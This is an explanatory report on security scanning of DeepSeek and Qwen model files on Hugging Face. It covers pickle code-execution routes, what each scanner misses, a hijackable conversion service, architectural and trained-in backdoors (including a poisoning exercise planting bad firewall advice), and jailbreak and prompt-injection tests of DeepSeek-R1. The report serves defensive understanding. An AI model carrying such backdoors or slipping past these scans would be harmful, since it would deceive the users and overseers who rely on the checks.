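# Security scan results for DeepSeek and Qwen model files on Hugging Face

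## How model files are shared and scanned on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, the largest public website for sharing AI models. Anyone can open an account and upload a model, and anyone can download most models for free. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder that belongs to one account and keeps a history of every change to its files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, both publish their models on the Hub, and thousands of other accounts repost them. Hugging Face runs several security scanners on all these files and shows the results next to them. Each result applies to one file in one account's repository, so a clean result for DeepSeek's own upload does not apply to another account's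 copy.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced on September 3 that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of December 4, the two companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 and still needed clearance from regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Huang promised that the Hub would keep supporting open models "from every model builder", which would include Chinese developers. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety, but he did not mention the scanners.

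### What a repository contains

Most of the bytes in a DeepSeek or Qwen repository are weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which the publisher stores in arrays called tensors. Large models have so many weights that the publisher splits them across dozens of files. A short text file, config.json, records the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. Tokenizer files hold the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into the pieces the model works on. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights together with the files needed to load it.

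Some repositories also hold custom model code, Python files that define the architecture, because weights alone are not a working model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) distinguishes formats that hold everything needed to restore a model from formats that hold only the weights or the configuration and need a model definition from elsewhere. That definition usually comes from a library already on the user's machine, most often Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains. If a new architecture comes out before the library supports it, the publisher can put the definition in the repository as Python code.

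The official copy of a model is the one in the developer's own account. A reupload is another publisher's checkpoint posted under a new account, and it can be anything from an exact duplicate to a heavily altered version. Many uploaders convert the weights, rewriting the same numbers in a different file format so that a different program can run them. Others compress the weights by storing each number with fewer bits, which lets a model that would otherwise need a server run on a home computer. Fine-tuned reuploads have been trained further, which changes the numbers themselves. A single reupload is often converted, compressed and fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also tends to leave behind extra files such as training_args.bin, which *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, a documentation page from the security company Mend.io, describes as a file that standard model loading never reads.

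A reupload can also differ from the original in ways that malware scanners aren't built to detect. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek V4.1 was on the Hub with its refusals removed by the uploader, who was marketing it for cybersecurity work. In July 2026, the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models, from all developers, tagged as modified in this way. The Hub's scanners look for harmful code in files and don't test a model's answers, so a copy like this one can pass every scan.

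An impostor is a repository that uses a known model's name or settings but does not contain that model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a case uncovered by JFrog, a software security company. On November 24, 2026, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned copy of Meta's Llama 3.2, but its files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that also had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it.

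### How a model file can run code

The risk of opening a file depends largely on its format. Pickle, Python's general method for saving objects, causes most of the trouble. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for weights in PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build models.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out in order. The program keeps a stack, which is a pile of values, and each instruction takes its inputs from the stack and leaves its result there. Most of the instructions are simple, such as putting a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gathering the top few items into a list. At the end, a stop instruction makes the program return the object on top of the stack.

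Two kinds of instruction make pickle dangerous. An import instruction (GLOBAL or STACK_GLOBAL) names a function in a Python module, which the loader fetches and puts on the stack. A call instruction (REDUCE) then takes a function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back. Legitimate files need both. PyTorch, for example, rebuilds each tensor by importing one of its own functions and calling it with the tensor's shape and data. But the loader will do the same with nearly any function on the machine, including those that run operating system commands. Hugging Face notes that a pickle file cannot contain functions and can only refer to ones Python can already find. This offers little protection, because Python has built-in functions that execute text as code. All of this happens while the file is loading, before the user has typed anything to the model.

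*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds several less obvious instructions to the list. Some build objects or restore an object's saved state, and can run code as a side effect. Others alter objects that already exist, including ones outside the model. The paper also reports 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers of these files.

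Users can defend against malicious model files when loading them by setting weights_only=True in PyTorch. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the loader then accepts only tensors and simple values and does not import anything new while it runs. This is an allowlist, which blocks everything not explicitly permitted, so it also blocks some harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which PickleBall, another restricted loader, failed to open 51 of 252 benign models.

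Safetensors is a file format that holds only tensors and a description of them. It contains no code, so a program that opens the file just reads the numbers into memory.

GGUF stores a whole model in one file so that people can run it on their own computers. The file contains the weights, settings and a chat template, which is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The software that runs the model applies this template to every prompt. Qin and colleagues class GGUF as a data format, like safetensors, but JFrog (2025) lists it among the formats that can execute code. According to JFrog, the code can run when the model produces an answer, not when it loads.

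The last route is custom model code in the repository, which the Transformers library runs if the user sets trust_remote_code to True. An entry in config.json points to the Python files, and ThreatRoundup notes that they run before the library reads any weights. A repository that keeps all its weights in safetensors can therefore still run arbitrary code on the machine of anyone who turns the option on.

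### The scanners, in the order Hugging Face added them

The oldest layer of scanning is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program maintained by the networking company Cisco. Hugging Face scans every file in every repository with it, and according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a new scan starts at each commit, which is a saved change to the repository. ClamAV works mainly by comparing files with signatures, which are patterns that match known malware. For years it did little to detect pickle exploits. By August 2025, Cisco had released an update that lets ClamAV detect risky loading behavior in common model files such as .pt and .pkl, and had taken on the scanning of every public file on the Hub. Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning still carries an outdated warning that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits.

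Hugging Face built the second layer, picklescan, to cover the gap. JFrog describes it as a joint effort with Microsoft. Picklescan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and extracts the name of every function the file would import. It then checks those names against a list of safe imports and a list of unsafe ones, an approach Qin and colleagues call a hybrid of an allowlist and a blocklist. It rates each file "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". A name on neither list is rated "caution", so that result often means only that nobody has listed the function yet.

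Picklescan checks the names of the functions a file imports. It can detect a function capable of harm, but not whether the file uses it harmfully, and it relies on someone having already listed that function. Hugging Face says that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, and that it does not actively audit Python packages.

In October 2024 Hugging Face added its first outside scanner, Guardian, a commercial product from Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks now owns. In the announcement, *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, mcpotato and sean-pai wrote that Guardian would automatically scan all public model repositories as soon as their owners uploaded files. They also warned that some models would show no result for a while because over a million repositories were already waiting. Guardian covers many more formats than picklescan does, including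 that of Keras, a neural network library whose models can contain arbitrary Python code in a Lambda layer. It also unpacks compressed archives and examines the files inside.

According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe whatever the intent behind it, because attackers can disguise a payload (the part of a malicious file that does the harm) as something innocent. By April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, about 3.7% of the repositories were affected. Under Guardian's rule, these numbers count files that could run code in some way, so they are not a count of malware. Protect AI publishes the reports behind the verdicts in a public database, Insights DB.

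JFrog joined in March 2025 with nearly the opposite approach. Its scanner also begins by finding code inside a model file, but then decompiles the code into readable form and tries to determine what it does. JFrog's example is getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Import-matching scanners flag getattr because attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but the image-recognition model YOLO uses it to look up one of its own methods. JFrog's scanner would flag the attack but clear YOLO's use. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog likewise says such a tool is useful because code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

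JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists PyTorch, pickle, NumPy and GGUF among the file types its scanners cover, but not safetensors. If a DeepSeek or Qwen repository keeps its weights in safetensors, a clean JFrog result is probably based on the other files. JFrog says it examines configuration files as well as models on the Hub.

VirusTotal, the most recent addition, is a large database of malware reports, and the Hub has looked files up in it since October 2025. According to *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), Hugging Face compares only the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. It sends VirusTotal none of the contents, so VirusTotal does not open the file. If VirusTotal has analyzed an identical file before, the Hub shows the result, and the entry for an unsafe file links to its full public report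 (VirusTotal, 2025). Otherwise, there is no result to show.

An unchanged reupload has the same hash as the official file, so any VirusTotal results for one apply to the other. Converting, compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the bytes and therefore the hash. VirusTotal will usually have no record of a new community copy that has been modified in these ways, or of newly written malware.

In July 2026, the security menu in Hugging Face's documentation had an entry for each of these scanners except VirusTotal. It also had one for secrets scanning, which looks for passwords and access keys uploaded by mistake. The menu alone does not show whether the VirusTotal lookups have stopped or continue without a documentation page.

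### What a visitor sees

The Hub summarizes each file's scan results in a short label. Digregorio and colleagues list the labels as "No issue", "Suspicious" and "Unsafe", and report that the Hub shows the most severe verdict from any scanner. A visitor who wants to know what "Unsafe" means for a given file has to open the details and see which scanner flagged it, because Guardian and JFrog can, by design, reach different verdicts on the same code. Files that went through the pickle import scan also have a button that opens the list of imports. According to JFrog's documentation, the Hub's danger label and JFrog's own finding can differ in either direction.

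A file waiting for a scan may appear as queued or have no badge. Hugging Face says a missing badge can mean that the scan is running, waiting to start, or failed, and that scanning can take up to a few minutes. Each commit triggers a new scan, so a newly replaced file can also lack a result for a time, even in a repository that was previously clean.

Some files go without a scan result for longer than a few minutes, so a missing badge should not be read as "No issue". Qin and colleagues collected 10,125 files with extensions that suggested pickle and found that 1,266 had no valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan. For 580 of these this did not matter, because they do not need pickle for loading. But 685 were real pickle files, about 7% of all the pickle files in the sample. The most popular of them belonged to IBM's Granite account and had 2.6 million downloads a month, and it is unlikely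 that such a popular file was still waiting to be scanned.

Many people never see the badges because they download models with a command or a script. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloads models this way asks how to check one first. The reply describes an option in Hugging Face's API, off by default, that returns the scan results along with the list of files.

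### Whether a flagged file stays available

Hugging Face generally leaves flagged files available for download. Its documentation on malware scanning describes a message that warns users about an unsafe file and advice to the repository's owner to remove it, but does not mention blocking the download. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an older news article, reports that in most cases Hugging Face flags a problem but leaves the model up, and users download it at their own risk.

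More recent data fit this. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of malicious models on the Hub, records whether Hugging Face had flagged each model and whether it was still there in September 2026. Two flagged files were still up, though neither had any recorded downloads and one looks from its name like a scanner test. At least six unflagged files were gone, but the table does not record who removed them, and some uploaders may have removed their own. Popular flagged files stay up as well. In the sample that Qin and colleagues collected, 21 pickle files were labelled "unsafe", which they treat as false alarms, and the most popular had about 600,000 downloads a month.

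Removal seems to be a separate decision that people at Hugging Face make case by case. In the credential-stealing case from November 2026, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day they appeared, including the one that had drawn no warning. It is less consistent with models that contain nothing the scanners look for but may break its content policy. Stokel-Walker found that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, marketed for offensive hacking, but left up similar models from the same uploader. The company did not answer his questions about why.

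Organizations can buy separate tools to block flagged files. JFrog sells a proxy that blocks downloads of models it rates as high-risk, Protect AI offers automatic blocking to paying Guardian customers, and Cisco's network products can block access to suspect models on the Hub. An individual who downloads a DeepSeek or Qwen copy directly from the Hub does so without any of these protections.

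## What the safetensors format prevents

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' official weights as safetensors files. Hugging Face created the format so that people could share weights without the risk of running someone else's code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The PyTorch Foundation began hosting the project in April 2026.

### What is in the file

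The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header that follows. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data, and everything after it is raw numbers. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the library, *Crate safetensors*, the header lists each tensor's name, the type of number it uses (dtype), its dimensions (shape), and where its bytes begin and end (data_offsets), counted from the start of the raw data. The publisher can also add notes under `__metadata__`, but every value there must be text.

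Qwen2-0.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024, makes a convenient example. Its config.json gives a hidden size of 896, which is how many values the model uses to represent each token, and an intermediate size of 4,864, the width to which each layer temporarily expands those values. One of the matrices that does the expanding in the first layer therefore has 4,864 rows and 896 columns. Alibaba stores the weights in BF16, a number type that takes two bytes, so the matrix takes up 4,864 × 896 × 2 = 8,716,288 bytes. If it were the only tensor in a file, the header would be:

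```
{"model.layers.0.mlp.gate_proj.weight":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[4864,896],"data_offsets":[0,8716288]}}
```

That is 102 characters. The library adds spaces to bring the header up to a multiple of eight bytes, in this case 104, and the complete file looks like this:

| Bytes | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 8 | The number 104 |
| 8 to 111 | 104 | The header and two spaces |
| 112 to 8,716,399 | 8,716,288 | The weights, row by row |

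In the real model file the matrix sits among many others, so its offsets are larger numbers, but they are still 8,716,288 apart.

### What the loader checks

Hugging Face's own safetensors loader checks a file's header before returning any weights, according to the version 0.7.0 source code in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*. It starts with the length field and rejects a file shorter than eight bytes, a header longer than 100,000,000 bytes, or a header that would run past the end of the file. The size limit stops an attacker from tying up a computer with an enormous JSON header. The loader then checks that the header is valid JSON, that each entry has the expected fields, and that the number type is one of the 20 the library supports.

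Next, the loader sorts the tensors by position. The first must start at byte 0 of the data, and each later one must start exactly where the previous one ended, which rules out gaps and overlaps. For every tensor, the loader repeats the multiplication above and checks that the result equals the distance between the offsets. If someone changed 896 to 897 in the Qwen header, the matrix would need 9,728 more bytes than the offsets allow, and the loader would reject the file. Last, the loader checks that the length field, the header and the tensors add up to the exact size of the file, and rejects the file if the total is off by even one byte.

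The rule against overlaps also protects the computer's memory. Without it, a small file could declare thousands of tensors that all point to the same bytes, and a program that copied each one could run out of memory. One of the library's tests checks that the loader rejects a file in which ten tensors point to the same 16 bytes.

The documentation requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the developers have left the check for this switched off in version 0.7.0. A stricter program could therefore reject a file that Hugging Face's loader accepts. This is a minor example of a parser mismatch, in which a scanner and a loading program read the same file differently.

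### Why loading the file runs no code

The loader never looks up a function named in the file. It stores each tensor's name in a table as a label, which a program can later use to retrieve the tensor. If an uploader named a tensor after a Python function that runs operating system commands, the loader would store the name like any other. An unknown number type produces an error. Shapes and offsets are whole numbers, and the loader passes on the raw data without interpreting it. The notes under `__metadata__` are text, although a badly written program could still do something unsafe with them.

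Whoever makes a pickle file chooses which functions the loader calls. The safetensors library instead always rebuilds tensors with its own code and takes only the dimensions and bytes from the file, so a scanner such as picklescan has no functions to check in a safetensors file.

PyTorch has made its pickle loading safer. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* says the library has used the restricted setting, weights_only=True, since version 2.6 unless the user turns it off. But the restricted loader still carries out instructions from the file, and it has had serious flaws. One flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier let a file run commands despite the setting, according to *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions before 2.10.0, that let a crafted file corrupt memory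 and potentially run code that way.

### The 2023 audit and later flaws

Hugging Face, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, commissioned an outside audit of the safetensors library. They wanted the results before making safetensors the default format for saved models. Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code from March 20 to 24, 2023, checked Hugging Face's fixes on April 26, and delivered their final report on May 3.

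*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) listed ten findings, none rated high severity: three medium, three low, three informational, and one undetermined. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but acknowledged that no audit can prove there are none.

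The most notable finding was that the loader accepted files with extra data after the last tensor. It checked that the tensors followed one another but not that the last one ended where the file did. Because some formats, including ZIP, tolerate unrelated bytes at the front, one program could read a file as a harmless safetensors model while another read it as a ZIP archive or a backdoored Keras model. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive and contains four such files. Hugging Face fixed the problem by adding a check on total length, but the check applies only to safetensors and not to data appended to a GGUF file.

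Two more of the medium findings concerned malformed files. A very large shape could overflow the size calculation, wrapping the result around to a smaller number that could pass the check. Hugging Face switched to arithmetic that detects overflow. It also added tests with deliberately broken files, because the existing tests had mostly covered valid input.

The use of JSON caused a problem that Hugging Face could not fully fix in its own library. The JSON standard does not specify what a program should do when the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects such a header, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular Go reader keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different tensors from the same file. Hugging Face improved the documentation, which now forbids duplicates but warns that "not all parsers may respect this". The auditors had also recommended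 that a later version replace JSON and add an identifying signature and a version number, but the current format includes none of these changes.

Dahlgren and colleagues counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The tenth was that the loader accepts tensors with no values. Hugging Face banned these, then allowed them again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. Three of the nine were resolved only with clearer documentation or a warning. These were the duplicate names, the lack of any check on unusual values such as infinity, and the unsafe loading, which later caused trouble, in the script that converts pickle files to safetensors.

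In June 2026, Snyk's vulnerability database listed no direct vulnerabilities in the safetensors package. However, in version 0.7.0, a function that programs can use to describe a tensor without loading it from a file still multiplies the dimensions without checking for overflow. A program that passed it an extremely large shape could crash.

Third-party safetensors loaders need separate scrutiny because the format's checks are in the loading program, not the file. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a C and C++ loader in which the usual way of fetching a tensor does not compare its shape with its offsets. A crafted file could make the program read memory beyond the end of the data. According to the write-up, this does not by itself allow code execution, and the loader has a separate validation function that catches the bad file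 if the programmer calls it.

### What the format leaves open

Safetensors protects users only from code hidden in the weights file, not from separate custom model code, which DeepSeek-R1's official repository includes. The trust_remote_code safeguard against such custom code has failed before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, that let a crafted repository run code despite the safeguard. The security company Zafran published the flaws on July 27, 2026. The library has roughly seven million downloads a month.

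Chat templates carry a similar risk. Publishers write them in Jinja, a template language, and Transformers runs them in a sandbox that limits what they can do. Hugging Face was still strengthening that sandbox in version 5.22.2 of Transformers, which Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* dates to November 6, 2026.

The loading software can also mishandle files that contain no code. A large model comes with an index, a text file that lists which weight file holds each tensor. According to *CVE-2026-75104 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Transformers did not check the file names in this index, so a malicious index could point outside the model's folder and make the library read other files on the computer. The attack would work even if every weight file in the repository were a valid safetensors file.

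The loader can confirm that the Qwen matrix has room for 4,358,144 values, but it does not check the values themselves. A matrix filled with random numbers would pass, as would a model trained to misbehave on certain prompts or one with its refusals removed, like the copy of DeepSeek V4.1 that Stokel-Walker reported.

A converted copy has a different hash from the original, so checking it means loading both versions and comparing their tensors, or repeating the conversion. Few people who download a model are likely to do either. A fine-tuned copy's weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a comparison cannot show whether the uploader made only the changes they described.

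### The conversion service

In 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer found a way to attack a Hugging Face service that converted older models from pickle to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including one they didn't own. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, loaded it, saved the tensors in the new format, and sent the result to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The pull requests came from an official Hugging Face account called SFconvertbot.

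A program has to open a pickle file before it can convert it to safetensors, and the conversion service opened files with PyTorch's unrestricted loader. Any code in the file would run on the machine doing the conversion. Trail of Bits had reported the same unsafe loading in the conversion script in 2023, but did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on the Hub. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. That helped people who ran the script themselves, but the web service used the same loading code without the prompt.

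HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes a first test on a private copy of the conversion service, using an image-recognition model with a harmless command added. The command ran, but the conversion failed because the new file differed in size from the original by more than 1%. This size check offered no real protection because it came after the loading step, when the attacker's code was already running and could interfere with it. A modified version of the file passed on the private copy and then on Hugging Face's live service, which created a pull request. HiddenLayer's account describes tests on both, although Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face's AI Platform* (2024) reported that the researchers used only a local copy.

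HiddenLayer's researchers concluded that an attacker could have stolen the access token for SFconvertbot and used it to send pull requests to any repository in the bot's name. They say they did not take the token. Repository owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google had accepted one for an image model with 3.8 million downloads a month, though HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model. HiddenLayer also built a simplified imitation of the service and found that changes made by malicious code remained after the page was reloaded. If the real service behaved the same way, an attacker could have altered every model that other people converted afterwards.

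HiddenLayer says it contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut down its conversion service or add safeguards, but its account does not include a reply. By March 2026, Hugging Face had changed the service to load pickle files with weights_only=True, as Trail of Bits had recommended in 2023. This closes the route HiddenLayer used, provided the service runs a version of PyTorch without the flaws later found in that setting.

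A safetensors file cannot run code when it loads, but a hijacked converter could have produced valid files with altered weights, and the loader would have accepted them. Community conversions of DeepSeek and Qwen models likewise match the originals only if the person or program that converted them did not change the weights.

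## Protect AI's scan of the official DeepSeek-R1 release

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Protect AI scanned the official repository with Guardian as soon as the files appeared and reported in a blog post that it found "no backdoors, remote code execution, or other vulnerabilities". Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. In the same post, the company rated R1 "High Risk" based on its tests of how the running model responds to hostile prompts.

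### The weights and the Python files

Guardian probably scanned commit 5a56bdb, which DeepSeek labelled "Release DeepSeek-R1". *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1*, a Hugging Face commit that copies the official repository into a new one, lists 163 safetensors files of weights. It also lists config.json and configuration_deepseek.py, a 199-line Python file that handles the model's settings. Another Python file, modeling_deepseek.py, defines the model's calculations.

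Safetensors files hold no code, so the clean result for those 163 files follows from DeepSeek's choice of format and is not evidence of much else about R1.

The Python files carried more risk. Transformers did not yet include R1's architecture, so anyone who loaded the model with that library had to set trust_remote_code=True, which runs DeepSeek's code. Protect AI wrote that this code "showed no concerns" at the time of the post but did not describe how it had checked.

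HiddenLayer, which sells a competing scanner, came to a similar conclusion on January 30. In *DeepSh*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) found "nothing overtly malicious or suspicious" in the official code. They also found that both Python files had the same hashes as those in the repository of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. Any check of V3's code, which DeepSeek had published in December 2024, therefore also applied to R1's. The two repositories' indexes of weight files were identical too, so the models' tensors have the same names and sit in the same numbered files, but their values can differ.

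Both companies warned that DeepSeek could change the code at any time. Other people can also propose changes. On the day of the release, the Hub user eltociear proposed a one-line "minor fix" to configuration_deepseek.py in *chore*. DeepSeek had probably not accepted it by January 30, since HiddenLayer still found the file identical to V3's. Users who want only checked code can tell Transformers to download a specific commit instead of the latest version. Protect AI had already marked some fine-tuned variants from other accounts as unsafe or suspicious.

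### Architectural backdoors

Protect AI warned that a model's architecture can itself contain a backdoor. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as typically "a parallel path from model input to model output". If a normal model turns an input x into an output f(x), an attacker can add a second calculation, g, so that the model returns f(x) + g(x). The attacker designs g to equal zero for ordinary inputs, so the model works normally, and to be large when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Palo Alto gives the example of a bank whose model reads the amounts on cheques. An attacker could use a backdoor in that model to change how much the bank pays in.

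*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrated the attack on models that process images, using only components common in such models. The backdoors survived even retraining the model from scratch on a new dataset. Retraining changes the weights, but g can consist of fixed operations that have no weights. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a later attack on shared servers, which often process several users' requests together in a batch. A backdoor in the architecture can let one user read or alter the model's answers to others in the same batch.

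A safetensors file does not record the architecture, so a backdoor of this kind in R1 would have to be in modeling_deepseek.py. It could be a few lines of ordinary arithmetic, which a scanner that checks for operating system commands or network connections would not detect. Someone who read the code might notice the extra path, so HiddenLayer's review is useful evidence, although the word "overtly" does not rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

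HiddenLayer also examined a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2 on R1's answers. The company found that the model's computational graph, a map of its calculations, had patterns much like those in Llama, Mistral and other open models. But HiddenLayer was trying to learn which models the smaller model was derived from, and that model has Qwen2's architecture, so the result provides almost no evidence about R1's own code.

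Guardian has a check for architectural backdoors, but it seems not to apply to R1. The check first covered ONNX, a format that stores the whole computational graph in the model file. By April 2025, Protect AI had extended it to SavedModel, a TensorFlow format that also stores the graph. DeepSeek published R1 in neither format. Unless Protect AI analyzed the architecture in some other way, its "no backdoors" result did not include a structural check of R1.

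Even where the check applies, a positive result is only a reason to look further. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records that the scanner flagged an Nvidia repository on July 27, 2026. The entry's description is "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor", but its verdict is "Suspicious". According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*, the warning means that a model has at least one non-standard path that someone should investigate. Many harmless models have parallel paths, and all the main language models use connections that carry data around a layer.

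The same page suggests converting a flagged model to safetensors. Conversion discards the suspicious graph, but the user is safe only if the architecture code that replaces it is clean.

### Which backdoors a file scan can find

People use "backdoor" to mean several things, and a file scanner can find only some of them. The table is based on Palo Alto's current rules, which may be broader than Guardian's were in January 2025.

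| Kind of backdoor | Where it would be | Can a file scan find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Pickle or Keras file | Yes, if the scanner recognizes it |
| Code in a chat template | GGUF file | Yes, if the scanner recognizes it |
| Harmful commands in custom model code | Python file | Yes, if the scanner reads Python and recognizes them |
| Extra path in a stored graph | ONNX or SavedModel file | Sometimes, as a suspicion |
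| Extra path in architecture code | Python file | Palo Alto lists no specific rule for it |
| Behavior learned in training | Weights, in any format | No |

A developer can create the last kind by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. The resulting weights look like any others. In AIRS Labs' *Module 7*, a training exercise for Palo Alto's scanner, students plant bad advice in 5% of a dataset, so that questions about firewalls get answers recommending that the user turn off security controls. They train one model on this data for 50 steps and compare it with a clean one. According to the exercise, both models should pass the scan. It lists "Behavioral backdoors in model weights" among the things the scanner does not catch.

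Palo Alto Networks' marketing is less clear on this. *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* says the product protects against "Neural Backdoors" by "Detecting Manchurian Candidate like models", a reference to a novel about a man brainwashed to kill on a signal. That sounds like behavior learned in training, but the company's detailed rules describe only backdoors in the architecture, which is consistent with the exercise. The exercise also seems to come from inside the company, since the schedule in *airs-workshop*, a course for Palo Alto's own consultants, includes a similar lab.

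Guardian therefore could not have found a backdoor if DeepSeek had trained one into R1's weights. Its result is good evidence that the official files did not contain the known kinds of malicious code, but it does not show how the model would respond to a secret trigger.

### The "High Risk" rating

The rating came from Recon, a Protect AI tool that sends attacks to a running model and examines the answers. According to *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock*, by Raina, Zhang and colleagues, Recon has a library of hundreds of known attacks, which Protect AI updates every week. Recon found that R1 had significant weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters added to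 a request to make the model comply, also worked. Protect AI also found problems with R1's answers to some legitimate business prompts. For example, R1 answered a question that a customer might ask a financial advice chatbot in a way that did not match what a company would want its chatbot to say.

HiddenLayer's tests gave similar results. A two-year-old jailbreak that newer models mostly resisted worked on R1. HiddenLayer also made R1 produce false statements by inserting text that looked like the model's earlier reasoning. It advised companies not to use R1 in production yet, even on their own computers, although it had found nothing malicious in the code.

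R1 can have both a clean file scan and a "High Risk" rating because Guardian checks whether the files could run an attacker's code on the user's machine, while Recon tests what the model writes once it is running. If someone saved R1's weights in a pickle file and added a payload, Guardian's result should change, but the model would answer Recon's prompts as before. If DeepSeek retrained R1 to resist jailbreaks, Recon's rating should improve and Guardian would still find nothing in the weights.

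A model's answers can do damage even when, as here, every file in the repository is clean. Protect AI points to agents, programs that let a model take actions such as sending messages or changing files. An attacker who controls what R1 writes in an agent may also control what the agent does.

Protect AI reported no vulnerabilities in the files but, further down the same post, "significant vulnerabilities" to jailbreaking. The shared word makes the two results easy to confuse, and news coverage often drops the distinction. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* covers tests of R1's responses by AppSOC, a security company, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily think that AppSOC had found malware in the download. Likewise, when a model is reported to have failed a malware test, the testers usually got it to write malware.

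Recon could also miss a trained-in backdoor, because one of its prompts would have to contain the trigger to expose it. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Data Poisoning?* acknowledges that a model trained on manipulated data "might even pass testing".

Protect AI had a commercial interest in these results. It sold Guardian, Recon and Layer, a product that controls a model's prompts and outputs, and in the post it recommends its products for the risks it describes. The clean file result is still fairly credible, because a company selling a scanner gains more from finding a problem and a competitor also found nothing. The "High Risk" rating calls for more caution, because it gives companies a reason to buy Layer. HiddenLayer's examples support the general finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but HiddenLayer sells similar products.

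### Official Qwen files and later DeepSeek releases

No security company appears to have published a report on official Qwen files comparable to Protect AI's post on R1. The closest equivalents are entries in Insights DB, which Palo Alto now runs. Protect AI's *Qwen / Qwen3-0.6B* reports a "Safe" verdict from a July 8, 2025 scan and lists the repository's nine files. All the weights are in model.safetensors, and the other files hold settings, the tokenizer and documentation. None is a Python file, so users do not have to turn on trust_remote_code. The scan does not cover the library that supplies the architecture.

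Palo Alto Networks' *Qwen / Qwen3-8B* also lists no findings for deserialization (loading), backdoor or runtime threats in Qwen3-8B, a larger model, after a scan on November 21, 2025. Palo Alto Networks says Guardian had also scanned an earlier version on April 29.

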